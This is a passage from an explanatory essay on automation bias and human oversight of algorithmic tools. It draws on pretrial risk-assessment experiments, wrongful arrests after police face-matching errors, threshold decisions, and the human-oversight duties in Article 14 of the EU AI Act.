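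A better estimate of risk does not necessarily produce a better decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked 2,140 volunteers to make decisions as well as predictions. The tool made predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight people gave to risk. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government home-improvement loans, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3% less aid. In signal detection terms, the tool improved people's evidence but also caused an unplanned shift in their cutoff.

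Green and Chen argue that volunteers in such experiments behave much like judges. The racial pattern supports their argument, since both volunteers and some judges responded to the tool in ways that worked against Black defendants. In both settings, people's decisions also improved less than the tool's accuracy would have allowed.

The two settings differ much more in how far people follow the tool. Volunteers moved most of the way towards the tool's answer, while Kentucky's judges rejected most recommendations to release people. Volunteers had little reason to resist, because they saw the same five facts as the tool, plus race and gender, and nobody would blame them for a crime. Judges hear from lawyers, see the defendant and have to answer for the outcome. Laboratory results also vary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of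 cases after seeing a tool's advice, although this measures how often people changed their answers rather than how far they moved.

The experiments also didn't capture the return to old habits, which took years in Kentucky. A 20-minute session with a volunteer can't show whether a court will still follow a score after five years.

### Face matching and the similarity threshold

Police face-matching software compares a photograph, often a still from a security camera, with a *gallery* of stored pictures, such as arrest or driving licence photographs. The software gives each comparison a similarity score. A police force can set a *similarity threshold*, so that the software returns only matches that score high enough, or ask for a *candidate list* of the closest faces, however poor the matches are. With a fixed list of ten and no threshold, the software returns ten pictures of other people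 whenever the person in the photograph is not in the gallery.

The chance that two pictures show the same person depends on how many faces the software has searched as well as on how similar the pictures are, so a similarity of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that they show the same person. At a threshold that lets through one false match in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs will return about ten wrong people.

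In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition to compare the members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, at the default threshold of 80%. In about 13 million comparisons, the software wrongly matched 28 members, or one in 19, with people who had been arrested. Amazon objected that it advised police to use a threshold of 99%. The objection was fair, since the test did not reflect recommended practice, but some users never change a default, as with autocorrect. Amazon suspended police use of its face matching in 2020.

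An officer who checks a facial-recognition match by eye is not an independent safeguard. The software has searched thousands or millions of faces for the one most like the suspect, so even a false match will usually look convincing to an officer or a witness. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches after a search returned his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video had picked him out of a photo line-up. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her photograph from a line-up that followed a false match. In both cases the second check probably repeated the software's error, because it also depended on resemblance.

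Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongly arrested after face matches, and that 15 police departments had arrested people without other evidence linking them to the crime. These cases show that officers sometimes follow wrong matches, but not how often, because a match that an officer rightly rejects seldom leaves a public record.

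In Britain, police leaders changed the match threshold for many users at once. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that they had raised it for searches of the national police database after tests found more false matches for women, Black people and younger people. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision the month after making it. The percentages alone can't settle who was right, because they don't separate lost identifications from avoided mistakes.

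### What the law expects of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it.

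When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Even with separate checks, both people would be judging a face the software had selected for its resemblance.

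These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in policing and the courts, and the 2028 date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

American courts have likewise relied on human discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two rulings in which the Indiana and Wisconsin supreme courts allowed risk scores in sentencing as long as judges decided how much weight to give them.

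Whether such oversight corrects wrong output depends on what the overseer knows that the tool does not. The Allegheny workers had information from the call and the correct records, and they caught many scores that were too low. Green and Chen's volunteers had almost no extra information and could not tell when the tool was accurate. Knowing about automation bias doesn't supply this information. In the flight experiments described earlier, people told to verify the automation still made errors.

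Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest overreliance and should ease fears of automation bias. But frequent overrides are weaker evidence against overreliance than they seem, because a judge could reject half of all recommendations to release people and still accept every mistaken "high risk" label. To check for this, researchers would have to determine which release recommendations and which "high risk" labels were wrong, which is especially hard for defendants whom the judge detains.

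Police could test their own oversight more easily. A force could search for people it knows are not in the gallery, mix the results into officers' ordinary work, and count how often officers accept a false match, before anyone makes an arrest. Article 14 requires that people be able to reject wrong output, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.
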